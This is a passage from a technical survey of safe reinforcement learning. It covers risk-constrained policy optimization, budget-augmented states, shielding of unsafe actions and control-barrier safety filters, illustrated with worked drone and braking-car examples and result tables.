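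In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) compare estimators by their *relative variance*, the variance divided by the square of the quantity estimated. With N runs, the relative variance is proportional to 1/(pN) for a count of violations that occur with probability p, and to 1/(qN) for CVaR over the worst fraction q of runs. Estimating CVaR for the worst 1% instead of the worst 10% therefore takes about ten times as many runs for the same relative precision. The relative variance of the gradient estimates scales the same way, so a small batch can also move the policy in the wrong direction.

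Some methods avoid the shortage by assuming that the total cost follows a normal distribution. In an experiment by Tangri and Calliess with a four-legged robot, a normal distribution with the measured mean and variance gave a violation probability of around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

### Bounds from the mean and variance

Cantelli's inequality uses the mean μ and variance σ² without assuming a shape for the distribution. For any k > 0,

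P(Z ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²).

The drone has a mean cost of 1 and a variance of 19. For a cost of at least 20, k is 19 and the bound is 19/(19 + 361) = 5%, which equals the true probability. For a cost of at least 2, k is 1 and the bound is 19/20 = 95%, although the true probability is still 5%.

If costs can take any value, no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter than this one. For example, a cost that is 2 in 95% of runs and −18 in the other 5% has the same mean and variance as the drone's cost, and it reaches 2 as often as the bound allows. The drone's cost counts steps in the zone, so it cannot be negative. Markov's inequality applies to non-negative costs and, using only the mean, limits the probability of reaching 2 to 50%.

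Tangri and Calliess turn Cantelli's inequality into a training constraint in an algorithm called Canary. To keep the probability of exceeding d at or below ε, it requires

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)² and μ ≤ d.

Any policy that meets these conditions also meets the CVaR limit at the same ε, and therefore the chance constraint. However, far fewer policies meet them. With ε = 5% and d = 2, a drone whose bad flights each have a cost of 20 is allowed only about one bad flight in 1,900, compared with one in 200 under CVaR.

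Canary extends CPO's trust-region update, which requires a cost for each step. The mean total cost is already a sum of such costs, but its variance depends on the square of the total. Canary therefore adds the accumulated cost y to the state. Without discounting, a step with cost c raises the squared total by c² + 2yc. For example, a cost of 1 after an accumulated 3 raises it from 9 to 16.

Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far one exact update can overshoot the two conditions. Like CPO's bound, it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², so it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. It also leaves out errors in the estimated costs and advantages. Their experiments used undiscounted costs (γ = 1), which the bound does not cover.

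The experiments tested Canary with ε = 2% on a four-legged robot with a battery budget (EcoAnt), a Goal task (PointGoal) and a grid with icy tiles (IcyLake), training each method 30 times. For some of the methods, the table gives the probability of exceeding the limit and the reward, both averaged over the second half of training. In this comparison, CPO limits the probability of a violation, and CVaR-CPO is a trust-region method with a CVaR limit.

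| Method | EcoAnt: violations / reward | PointGoal: violations / reward | IcyLake: violations / reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 69% / 1,321 | 51% / 69 | 31% / 1.0 |
| CPO | 3.0% / 203 | 6.0% / 12 | 4.1% / 0.96 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 123 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2% / 81 | 1.1% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 0.67 |

Canary was the only one of these methods with an average violation rate below 2% in EcoAnt, but it earned the least reward in all three tasks. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, all its training runs ended with the Cantelli condition violated. Because the Cantelli inequality is loose, some policies in those tasks still had acceptable violation rates without meeting the condition that would have guaranteed them.

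Canary's estimates also do not get noisier as ε shrinks. Their relative variance is proportional to 1/(fN), where f is the share of runs with any cost. This helps with a robot that uses some battery power in every run, but not with the windblown drone, because 95% of its flights have no cost and add nothing to either moment.

### Risk measured step by step

An *optimized certainty equivalent* generalises the threshold formula for CVaR. It is the minimum over ν of ν + E[g(Z − ν)], where the function g determines how heavily large losses count. Choosing g(x) = max(0, x)/q gives CVaR, and g(x) = x gives the mean.

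*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies these measures to individual steps instead of whole runs. Without discounting, the windblown drone spends 1% of its steps in the zone, and the drone that cuts the corner on every flight spends 2%. The worst 10% of steps therefore have an average cost of 0.1 for the windblown drone and 0.2 for the corner-cutting one. CVaR over whole flights reverses this ranking, with 10 for the windblown drone and 2 for the corner-cutting one. A designer who wants to prevent rare, very costly flights should use the whole-run version.

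The single-step version is easier to optimise. Once ν is fixed, each step has an adjusted reward and cost, so an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can train the policy. An outer loop then updates ν and the multipliers.

For a fixed ν, there is no duality gap if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint strictly (Slater's condition). Lee and colleagues extend this result to the best ν by requiring Slater's condition to hold throughout a range of thresholds that contains the best ν. A sufficiently flexible neural network then leaves only a small gap. Nobody knows this range in advance, so the user must start from a reasonable guess. Without the extra condition, the method solves only an approximation to the original problem, and whether the gap vanishes in general is an open question.

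Lee and colleagues also prove that the outer loop converges to a nearly stationary point, up to an error from imperfect policy training. With noisy gradients, their bound on the number of rounds grows like 1/ε⁸, so halving the target error ε multiplies this bound by 256. Each round also requires training an approximately optimal policy.

In four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the point robot, the method had a cost of zero over the last 10 evaluation episodes. Unconstrained PPO had average costs between 38 and 207. The reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in the button-pressing task but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in Push. Ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence of safety, because a policy that violated its constraint in a quarter of episodes would still produce ten such episodes in a row about 6% of the time.

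### A budget in the state

Even at a very small q, a CVaR limit allows some runs to go over budget, while an almost-sure limit allows none. A policy can meet an almost-sure limit only if it has the remaining budget as an input. *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"; Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state.

Let wₜ be the budget d minus all discounted costs before step t. The next step uses up γᵗcₜ, so wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − γᵗcₜ. This update depends on the time t, which is inconvenient for a policy that should look only at the current state. Dividing by the current discount, zₜ = wₜ/γᵗ, removes the dependence:

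zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ, with z₀ = d.

Without discounting, the formula subtracts each cost from the budget. A drone that starts with a budget of 2 has 1 left after its first step in the zone, 0 after the second and −1 after the third. With γ = 0.99, the scaled budget grows from 2 to about 3 over 40 safe steps, because later costs count for less.

Because costs are never negative, the single limit on the total is equivalent to requiring zₜ ≥ 0 at every step. Sauté RL enforces this by replacing the reward with a penalty of −n at every step where zₜ is negative. The result is an ordinary MDP with no separate constraint or multiplier, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. Sootla and colleagues implemented the change as a wrapper around the simulator and used it with PPO, TRPO and three other algorithms.

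If n is infinite and some policy is certain to avoid the penalty, an optimal policy for the new problem provably stays within the budget with probability one and earns the most reward possible under that limit. If a strong enough gust can push costs over the budget whatever the drone does, every policy has an infinite expected penalty, so the objective does not rank any policy above another.

Including the remaining budget, z, in the state can also let policies work at different budgets without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies with random budgets between 5 and 100, and these policies then worked at budgets of 40 and 80. In one task, removing z from the state made the policy so cautious that it left much of its budget unused. A policy that relies on z needs its costs measured in deployment so that z can be updated.

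### What a finite penalty gives up

In software, n must be finite, so the risk of overspending may be worth taking. Suppose a windy shortcut earns 10 more than a detour but overspends the budget in 5% of flights. If the penalties in a flight that overspends total 100, the expected penalty is 5 and the shortcut is still the better choice. If they total 300, the expected penalty is 15 and the detour is better. If the shortcut overspent in only one flight in a million, the penalties would have to total more than 10 million to make the detour better.

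As the finite penalty n grows, the optimal value of the problem approaches that of the problem with an infinite penalty. The policy for any particular n may still be unsafe, and training with a very large n is hard. In a double-pendulum task where ordinary costs were between 0 and 1, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs. Raising it to 10,000 or more produced additional outliers, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems, although the differences were small.

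The theorem also concerns an optimal policy, which a neural network only approximates. In a simpler pendulum task, all test runs of the modified PPO, TRPO and SAC (another general algorithm) stayed within the budget, while some runs of CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it. Sootla and colleagues describe these results as safety with probability one, but 500 test runs per algorithm without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%. On a harder Safety Gym task, a few runs did exceed the budget. A CVaR-constrained method also left many outliers in their experiments.

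Sauté RL does not guarantee that the constraint is met during training, when the agent may have to violate it many times before learning to avoid the penalty. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also did not address problems with several constraints, each of which would add a variable to the state.

A budget is unnecessary when the aim is to stay out of certain states altogether. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) instead maximise the long-run rate at which the system survives inside a set of permitted states. Only a rate of 1 per step means that the system never leaves the set. An emergency controller maximises this rate against the worst actions of a regular controller. The regular controller minimises the average running cost given that the system survives.

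Lin and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm converges when there are finitely many states and actions. They assume that the system can move between any two permitted states under every policy, and that some emergency policy meets the safety requirement. They tested the algorithm on a grid world and on a Safety-Gymnasium car task with a fixed layout.

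## Shielding

The emergency controller of Lin and colleagues learns by trial and error to keep a system inside a set of permitted states. A *shield* has the same purpose but is calculated before learning starts. It sits between the policy and the system and blocks or replaces unsafe actions, both in training and in deployment. It works with any policy because it checks the actions, not the network that produced them.

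Shields come from the study of reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) dates the first work on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018.

### Building a shield

The designer supplies a model and a specification. The model lists the states, the actions and the possible outcomes of each action. It needs only the features that matter for safety, so a model of a delivery drone includes its position and the wind but can leave out the temperature and the delivery address. The specification is a rule such as "never hit a building", usually written in linear temporal logic. Standard methods combine the rule with the model so that breaking the rule means reaching an *unsafe* state. For a rule with a deadline, for instance, they add the elapsed time to the state.

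The next step treats the environment as an opponent in a game. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome that the model permits, however unlikely. A state is *dangerous* if the environment can force the system into an unsafe state from there sooner or later, whatever the agent does. The calculation works backwards:

1. Start with the set of unsafe states.
2. Add every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in the set.
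3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The remaining states form the safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. From each state in this set, at least one action is guaranteed to keep the system in the set.

In the invented grid below, a drone can hover or move one cell north, east, south or west, and it cannot leave the grid. In the two gusty cells, the wind may carry it two cells east of where it was heading.

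| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | Safe | Gusty, dangerous (second pass) | Gusty, dangerous (first pass) | Building |
| Row 2 | Safe | Building | Building | Building |
| Row 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The first pass adds C3, because every action there can end in a crash. If the drone flies west, for example, a gust can carry it into the building at D3. The second pass adds B3, because flying west from there can end in C3, which the first pass added, and the other actions can end in C3 or in a building. The third pass adds nothing, since a drone in A3 can hover or fly south without meeting a gust.

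The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the safe set. In A3 it therefore blocks the move east to B3, even though B3 is open air and a drone that turned back at once could not crash until two steps later. The shield does not interfere with a policy that already avoids the alley. The backward calculation takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the model.

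### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions, and the agent chooses among them. In A3 the list is "hover, south". Some common algorithms, including PPO and deep Q-learning, have masked versions that accept such a list. A pre-shield can be hard to add to an algorithm without a masked version.

A *post-shield* lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works with any algorithm. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the safe action most similar to the original, or the agent's own second choice. For a policy that outputs probabilities, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) removes the unsafe actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a policy in A3 flies east with probability 50%, flies south with 30% and hovers with 20%. If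 flying east is unsafe, the shielded policy flies south with 60% and hovers with 40%.

Overwriting actions can distort learning. Suppose the agent picks east in A3, the shield substitutes south, and the drone then delivers its parcel. If the algorithm credits the reward to east, it learns to prefer the blocked action. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield chose. Frequent overwriting can also slow exploration.

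Either kind of shield can speed up learning by keeping the agent out of states that end in a crash. It can also slow learning, because unsafe states may contain information useful for the task. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge with a shield, since the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This holds only if the shield's corrections stay the same throughout training.

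The agent may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks. Koenighofer and colleagues consider this an advantage because the reward function can be simpler. It also means the operator should not remove the shield after training.

### What the absolute guarantee rests on

If the system starts in the safe set, a shield built this way guarantees that the system never reaches an unsafe state. This holds in every run and from the first training step, so the shield meets an almost-sure constraint, unlike CPO and the Lagrangian methods. The shield requires a list of possible outcomes, but not their probabilities.

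The guarantee depends on the model including every outcome that can occur in the real system. If gusts also reached A3, a hovering drone could end up in C3, and the shield above would have allowed it. If the model left out the gust entirely, all of row 3 up to the building would look harmless. A shield also can't correct faulty inputs. As Koenighofer and colleagues point out, it can keep the system out of any state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle.

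A designer can make the model more cautious by adding possible outcomes, but each addition enlarges the dangerous set. If no safe action is left in the starting state, no absolute shield exists, and the designer has to relax the specification. A deployed shield also needs a fallback, such as landing or the least risky action, in case the system leaves the safe set anyway.

Shields suit rules that forbid something. They are less suited to rules that require something to happen, such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination", because no finite flight proves that the drone has broken the rule. A shield can keep the drone out of states from which it cannot arrive, such as those with too little battery, but it cannot stop the drone from hovering forever unless it also decides when to take control.

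### Two drone demonstrations

Koenighofer and colleagues tested an absolute shield on a simulated grid in which a drone had to deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone. They modeled the second drone as trying to collide with the first, so the guarantee covered anything it might do. They trained a masked version of PPO with and without a pre-shield, five times each, for about 100,000 steps. The agent received a reward at the destination, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for every step.

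The shielded agent never broke the safety rule and learned the task much faster. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, but only after many violations. The speed-up may be smaller in tasks where safety is easier to learn, because the hard part of this task was avoiding the other drone, which the shield handled.

The second demonstration allowed some risk. In each cell the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in a set direction. The shields blocked any action whose risk of a crash within 20 steps exceeded a threshold of 0, 3% or 5%. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes in training. The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them, and with a threshold of 0 it flew all the way around them, which lowered its final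 reward.

The agents with thresholds of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed no risk. In both demonstrations the shield's model matched the simulator, so neither tests what happens when the model is wrong.

### Risk within a horizon

A probabilistic shield requires the probability of each outcome. Koenighofer and colleagues call an action safe if an agent that takes it and then behaves as safely as possible has a probability of at most ε of reaching an unsafe state within h steps. The horizon h might be the length of the mission or the expected battery life. Over unlimited time, even a very rare accident can become almost certain, so an infinite horizon can make the shield nearly as strict as an absolute shield.

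Suppose that a gust in the alley has a probability of 10% at each step. Write x(s, h) for the smallest possible crash probability from state s within h steps. The safest action in both alley cells is to fly west, so

x(C3, h) = 0.1 + 0.9·x(B3, h − 1) and x(B3, h) = 0.1·x(C3, h − 1).

Within one step, the risk is 10% from C3 and zero from B3. Within two steps, the risk from B3 rises to 1%. As the horizon grows, the risks settle at 11.0% from C3 and 1.1% from B3. With a threshold of 5%, the shield lets the drone enter B3 but then allows it to fly only west, since flying further east would carry a risk of about 20%.

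However, the threshold applies to each decision separately. Once the drone is back in A3, its earlier risk no longer counts, and it may enter the alley again. After 50 such trips, the probability of a crash is about 42%, although every action had a risk below 5%. The risk accumulates in the same way as a 1% risk per step, which reaches 63% over 100 steps.

A local threshold ε does give a weak bound on total risk. The total over a run of T steps is at most Tε if the shield calculates risk up to the end of the run, falls back on the least risky action when necessary, and starts from a state with a safe action. To keep the total risk to 5% over 100 steps, a designer would need a threshold of 0.05% per action, which might block almost every action.

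Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can violate the overall specification even with a local shield. They chose the local rule because the alternatives have drawbacks too. A shield that tracks earlier risks would restrict the agent because of dangers it has already survived, and tends to be conservative and hard to compute. The other alternative, blocking any action that would be too risky if repeated, can leave the agent with no permitted actions even when safe policies exist.

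### Why no probabilistic shield is both safe and fully permissive

An absolute shield makes every policy safe and is maximally permissive, meaning that it never changes a policy that was already safe. In May 2026, Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can do both for every problem when the permitted probability of harm is strictly between 0 and 1.

In one example, the agent has an equal chance of entering the left or right branch. In each branch, it can take a harmless action or one that certainly leads to disaster. The total probability of disaster must not exceed 50%.

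| Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of disaster | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0% | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmless | 50% | Yes |
| Harmless | Harmful | 50% | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmful | 100% | No |

Suppose the agent arrives on the left and proposes the harmful action. A maximally permissive shield has to allow it, because the policy in the second row is within the limit. It also has to allow the harmful action on the right, because the policy in the third row is within the limit. But a shield that allows both actions also allows the policy in the fourth row, which always ends in disaster. If the shield blocks either action, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

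The limit concerns all possible runs, but the shield observes only one. On the left, it cannot observe what the policy would have done on the right. A more accurate record of the current run would not supply that information.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues next consider shields that give up part of one goal. Their *optimistic* shield calculates risk as though the policy behaved as safely as possible on every branch it did not visit. It adds up the extra risk along the current run, weighted by the probability of getting that far, and allows risky choices as long as the sum stays within the budget, which is the limit minus the smallest achievable risk. In the two-branch example, the budget is 50% and a harmful action on either side uses 0.5 × 100% = 50%, so the shield allows both. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but the total risk can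 exceed the limit.

The *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst possible behaviour on unvisited branches, so it allows a risky choice only after the policy has avoided enough risk along the current run to compensate. In the two-branch example it blocks both harmful actions, so the risk is zero. The total risk always stays within the limit, but the shield can block policies that were safe.

In another of their examples, the first two steps each offer an optional 10% risk, and the third has an unavoidable 10% risk. The total risk ranges from 10% to 27.1%, and the limit is 20%. A policy that takes the first optional risk half the time adds 4.5 percentage points to the minimum. The optimistic shield allows this because its budget is 10 points. The pessimistic shield blocks it because it requires a choice to be 7.1 points safer than the worst one, and this choice is only 4.05 points safer.

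A *saturated* shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. For the two branches, one saturated shield allows the harmful action on the left and blocks it on the right, and another does the reverse. A third allows it with a probability of up to one half on each side. These shields are equally safe, so the designer must choose where to permit the risk. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof does not give a method for computing one.

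One construction enlarges a shield step by step, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. It goes through a log of situations and choices. For each entry, it calculates the worst total risk of any policy that could pass the shield if it also allowed that choice. If this risk is within the limit, the shield allows the choice from then on. The order of the log matters, because early entries can use up the risk that later, more useful ones would need.

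The log can also grow while the agent runs, as long as updates happen only between episodes. If the shield updated immediately, it would allow the harmful action on the left in runs that go left and on the right in runs that go right, which would again make disaster certain. With updates between episodes, the shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on.

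Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a corridor, two drone-delivery problems and a power-management problem. The table shows results for the smaller drone problem, which has 1,859 states. The limit was 20%, and the agent was trained without regard to safety. The local shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a set margin.

| Shield | Probability of harm | Share of actions allowed |
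|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Absolute | 0% | 20.7% |
| Local | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built while running | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The local shield had no effect here, and in many of the other tests it behaved either like no shield or like the absolute shield. In practice, the pessimistic shield was also too conservative, and the optimistic shield was no better than the local one. All three constructed shields stayed within the limit, and the two that take history into account used most of the permitted risk.

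Constructed shields need data, however. When an agent acted at random on the same drone problem, the shield built from a log allowed 72.2% of actions, the same share as the absolute shield. A random agent rarely repeats a history, so data from one run seldom applies to the next. The version that ignores history allowed 81.2%. In most tests, the share of allowed actions came close to its maximum after about 40,000 construction steps.

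### A risk budget without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate. Its algorithm, ProSh, trains a *backup critic* to predict the smallest future cost achievable after each action, and a backup policy that always takes the safest action. The main policy receives a risk budget as part of its state and proposes a probability and a budget for each action. If the average of the proposed budgets exceeds the available budget, the shield mixes in the backup action until the two are equal.

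Suppose the available budget is 2 and costs are undiscounted. A drone's policy proposes a shortcut with probability 80% and a detour with probability 20%, and the critic predicts costs of at least 6 for the shortcut and 1 for the detour. The proposal's expected cost is therefore at least 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5, which exceeds the budget. The shield gives the proposal a weight of 25% and the detour a weight of 75%. This lowers the probability of the shortcut to 20% and the bound on expected cost to 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

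A drone that takes the shortcut continues with a budget of 6, so individual runs can go well over 2. ProSh limits the expected cost, unlike Sauté RL, which applies its budget to every run. Its guarantee is that the expected discounted cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where x₀ is the starting budget and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The costs must not be negative, and x₀ must be at least as large as the critic's estimate of the smallest achievable cost.

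This bound also applies during training, but it is useful only if the critic is accurate everywhere. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.05, the permitted excess is 10. Early in training the error may be much larger, and the user has no direct way to measure it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest starting with a limit below the real one to leave a margin. They also cite conditions under which the error shrinks to zero, such as exact learning on a finite table with enough exploration.

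Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield preserves the best achievable reward only when the environment is deterministic and the critic's error vanishes. Randomness can reduce the reward because ProSh passes any spare budget on equally to all possible next states. In the two-branch example, a budget of 0.5 therefore permits the harmful action half the time on each side. If that action earned a large reward on the left and none on the right, the best policy would use the whole budget on the left, but ProSh could not. For future work, they propose learning where risk is most worthwhile.

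ProSh was tested on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with cost limits of 10 or 5 and three training runs per task. Its cost stayed below the limit throughout training in the two velocity tasks, and after a brief initial period in the two Circle tasks. In the two Goal tasks, the average cost was below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. The only safer method in the Goal tasks, PPO with Sauté RL's budget, received almost no reward, while CPO received somewhat more reward than ProSh but exceeded the limit even late in training.

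### Partial and delayed observation

So far the shield has had access to the exact state. Suppose instead that the drone's sensor cannot distinguish A1 from A3. Flying east is safe in A1 but dangerous in A3, so the shield has to block it in both. A shield that also tracks past actions can block fewer safe moves. After two moves south, the drone must be in A1, so the shield can allow it to fly east.

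In general, computing policies for systems with partial observation is hard or even undecidable. As a practical compromise, Koenighofer and colleagues describe computing only some of the safe actions and blocking all others. The agent loses some safe actions it could have used, but the safety guarantee still holds if the model is correct. In earlier experiments, agents with such shields also learned faster in some cases.

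A shield also needs memory to handle delays. If position reports arrive two steps late, the shield must account for every position the drone could have reached since the last report. It can do this by storing that report and the two actions taken since. With five possible actions, this multiplies the number of states by up to 25.

### How the state space grows

The backward calculation is fast for each state, but the number of states grows quickly. One drone on a 20-by-20 grid has 400 possible positions, two have 160,000 combinations, and three have 64 million. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Continuous motion requires either a discretised model or safety filters from control engineering.

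A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not at high speed, so position alone does not determine safety. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, build shields that also limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The shield needs the current position to check speed, the current and previous positions to check acceleration, and the current and two previous positions to check jerk. Cano and colleagues prove that in general no shorter memory is enough.

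One test grid has 1,681 positions, which gives about 4.7 billion sequences of three positions. The car can move at most five cells in each direction per step, and restricting the calculation to possible moves leaves about 2.2 million sequences. The standard construction took 40 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of memory on this problem, while a version that stores one position fewer took 1.9 seconds and 0.22 gigabytes.

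A third version handles the limits in order: it finds the sequences that are safe with respect to speed, checks acceleration only for those, then repeats this for the remaining limits. On a grid of about 65,000 positions with four limits, this removed roughly 90% of the candidates at the later stages. The calculation finished in 24 seconds, while the other two versions ran out of time after 60 seconds. With looser speed and acceleration limits and faster cars on the same grid, the early stages removed almost nothing and all three versions ran out of time. The speedup therefore depends on how strict the simpler limits are.

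### Current tools

Until recently, users of probabilistic shields had to connect specialised verification software to their training code by hand. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, released TempestPy, a Python library built on Tempest, to remove this step. They believe Tempest is the only available tool for building shields in probabilistic environments. TempestPy works with Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulators.

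To use TempestPy, the user writes a model in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems, and states a safety property and a threshold. The user also supplies a function that translates the simulator's observations into states of the model. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training. A wrapper around the simulator then applies the pre-shield or post-shield at each step. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield allows the least risky ones.

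Writing the model remains the hardest part. To help newcomers, Pranger and Könighofer also released MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents that translate automatically into PRISM. In one test, the agent had to pass slippery tiles next to lava. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it had few accidents and earned high rewards early in training, while an unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout. In another, an opponent patrolled a fixed route and could catch the agent. The agent with an absolute shield soon learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture.

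Pranger and Könighofer say their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. The threshold limits the risk of each action, so unless it is zero, the total risk of a run can exceed it. TempestPy also must store every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which represent many states at once.

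## Safety filters for continuous control

A shield for a grid world can check every action in turn, but a brake pedal has infinitely many positions. Designers of continuous controllers therefore use a *safety filter*, which solves an optimisation problem at each step. If the policy proposes action u in state s, the filter applies the action a that solves

minimise ‖a − u‖² over a, subject to s′ ∈ S for every next state s′ that the model permits.

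S is a *safe set*, like the winning region of a shield. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this method action projection. As with an absolute shield, a system that starts in S stays there if the model covers every possible outcome, but the filter's optimisation problem must also have a solution at every step.

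### Braking for an obstacle

A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stopped obstacle 30 m ahead. It can brake at up to 8 m/s², and its policy proposes a new action every 0.5 s. Its stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, so the car is in the safe set with 5 m to spare. If the policy proposes coasting, the gap one step later would be 20 m, but the car would still need 25 m to stop, so the filter has to reject the proposal.

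Braking at b for one step lowers the speed to 20 − 0.5b and covers 10 − 0.125b metres. The car can still stop in time if

10 − 0.125b + (20 − 0.5b)²/16 ≤ 30.

The smallest b that satisfies this is about 3.8 m/s², so the filter replaces coasting with braking at that rate. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a train-control rule of the same form that a proof assistant can verify. The train may accelerate only if it could do so for a whole control cycle and still stop in time.

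The correction is mild, but it leaves no spare distance. The car is now moving at 18.1 m/s with a gap of 20.5 m, which is exactly its stopping distance, so it has to brake at the full 8 m/s² until it stops. Braking steadily at 6.7 m/s² from the start would have been more comfortable, but the filter minimises the change to the current action, regardless of the effect on later ones.

The answer is also sensitive to the assumed braking force. If a slope could reduce braking by up to 1 m/s², the mildest acceptable command would rise from 3.8 to 6.9 m/s². If it could reduce braking by 2 m/s², the stopping distance would be 33 m and the problem would have no solution. Feng and colleagues tighten such bounds at run time using noisy measurements of the actual acceleration, so their filter becomes less restrictive as measurements accumulate. Their guarantee is probabilistic because noise can make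 the bounds wrong.

### A learned safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn the constraint from data. For each safety signal c, such as a temperature or a position, a neural network g estimates how strongly the action affects the next value:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a.

If the predicted value exceeds the limit C, the layer subtracts λg(s) from the proposal, where

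λ = (c(s) + g(s)·u − C)/‖g(s)‖².

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, its limit is 0.9, and the policy proposes a velocity of 1. With g = 0.1, the predicted position is 0.95. This gives λ = 5 and a corrected velocity of 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to the limit. The calculation takes almost no time, but the formula is correct only if at most one constraint is active. In a corner, where two constraints can be active, a correction that avoids one wall could push the ball into the other.

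Dalal and colleagues fitted the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and then trained a policy with the layer in place. They tested it ten times on each of four simulated tasks with a ball or a spaceship and observed no violations. Penalising the agent for approaching the walls left many violations, however wide the penalty zone. But the random episodes broke limits, so on a real system the data would have to come from existing logs.

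Zero violations is an experimental result. Wachi and colleagues' survey lists the method, as SafeLayer, among those with a training-time guarantee, but the original paper proves only that the correction is optimal for the linear model and does not bound that model's error.

The layer also checks only one step ahead. Even with a perfect prediction of the car's next gap, a layer enforcing a 2 m limit would let the car coast to a gap of 20 m and then to 10 m. From there, full braking still leaves a gap of 1 m and a speed of 16 m/s, so no action meets the limit. Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by starting corrections some distance before the limit. For the car at 20 m/s, that margin would have to be about 25 m, which is far too much in slow traffic.

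### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall. In the simplest version the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive constant. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the boundary, so h cannot become negative. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the condition is linear in the action too. Finding the closest acceptable action is then a quadratic programme, which standard solvers handle quickly.

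For the car, h can be the distance to spare, which is the gap minus v²/16. Braking at b changes h at a rate of −v + vb/8. With v = 20 and h = 5, the condition becomes b ≥ 8 − 2κ. The filter requires braking of at least 6 m/s² when κ = 1 and 4 m/s² when κ = 2, so a smaller κ makes the car brake earlier and harder.

With κ = 4, the condition permits coasting. Coasting would be safe if the filter acted continuously, because the filter would require more braking as h fell. But the car holds each action for 0.5 s, and coasting uses up the spare 5 m in 0.25 s. The guarantee requires either very frequent updates or a version of the condition designed for discrete steps.

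The main difficulty is finding a suitable h. Using the gap as h does not work, because braking changes the speed first and the gap only later. The condition would then be v ≤ κh, which does not contain the action, so the programme has no solution whenever v > κh. Krasowski and colleagues add that moving obstacles make h harder to find, and that the effort can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

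Disturbances must have known bounds, and the filter has to meet the condition for the worst of them. Actuator limits need separate attention because barrier functions do not in general guarantee that the required action is within the actuator's range (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024, *Safety Filtering While Training*). If the car's worn brakes could deliver only 5 m/s², the filter with κ = 1 would require 6 m/s² and have no solution.

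### Reachability analysis

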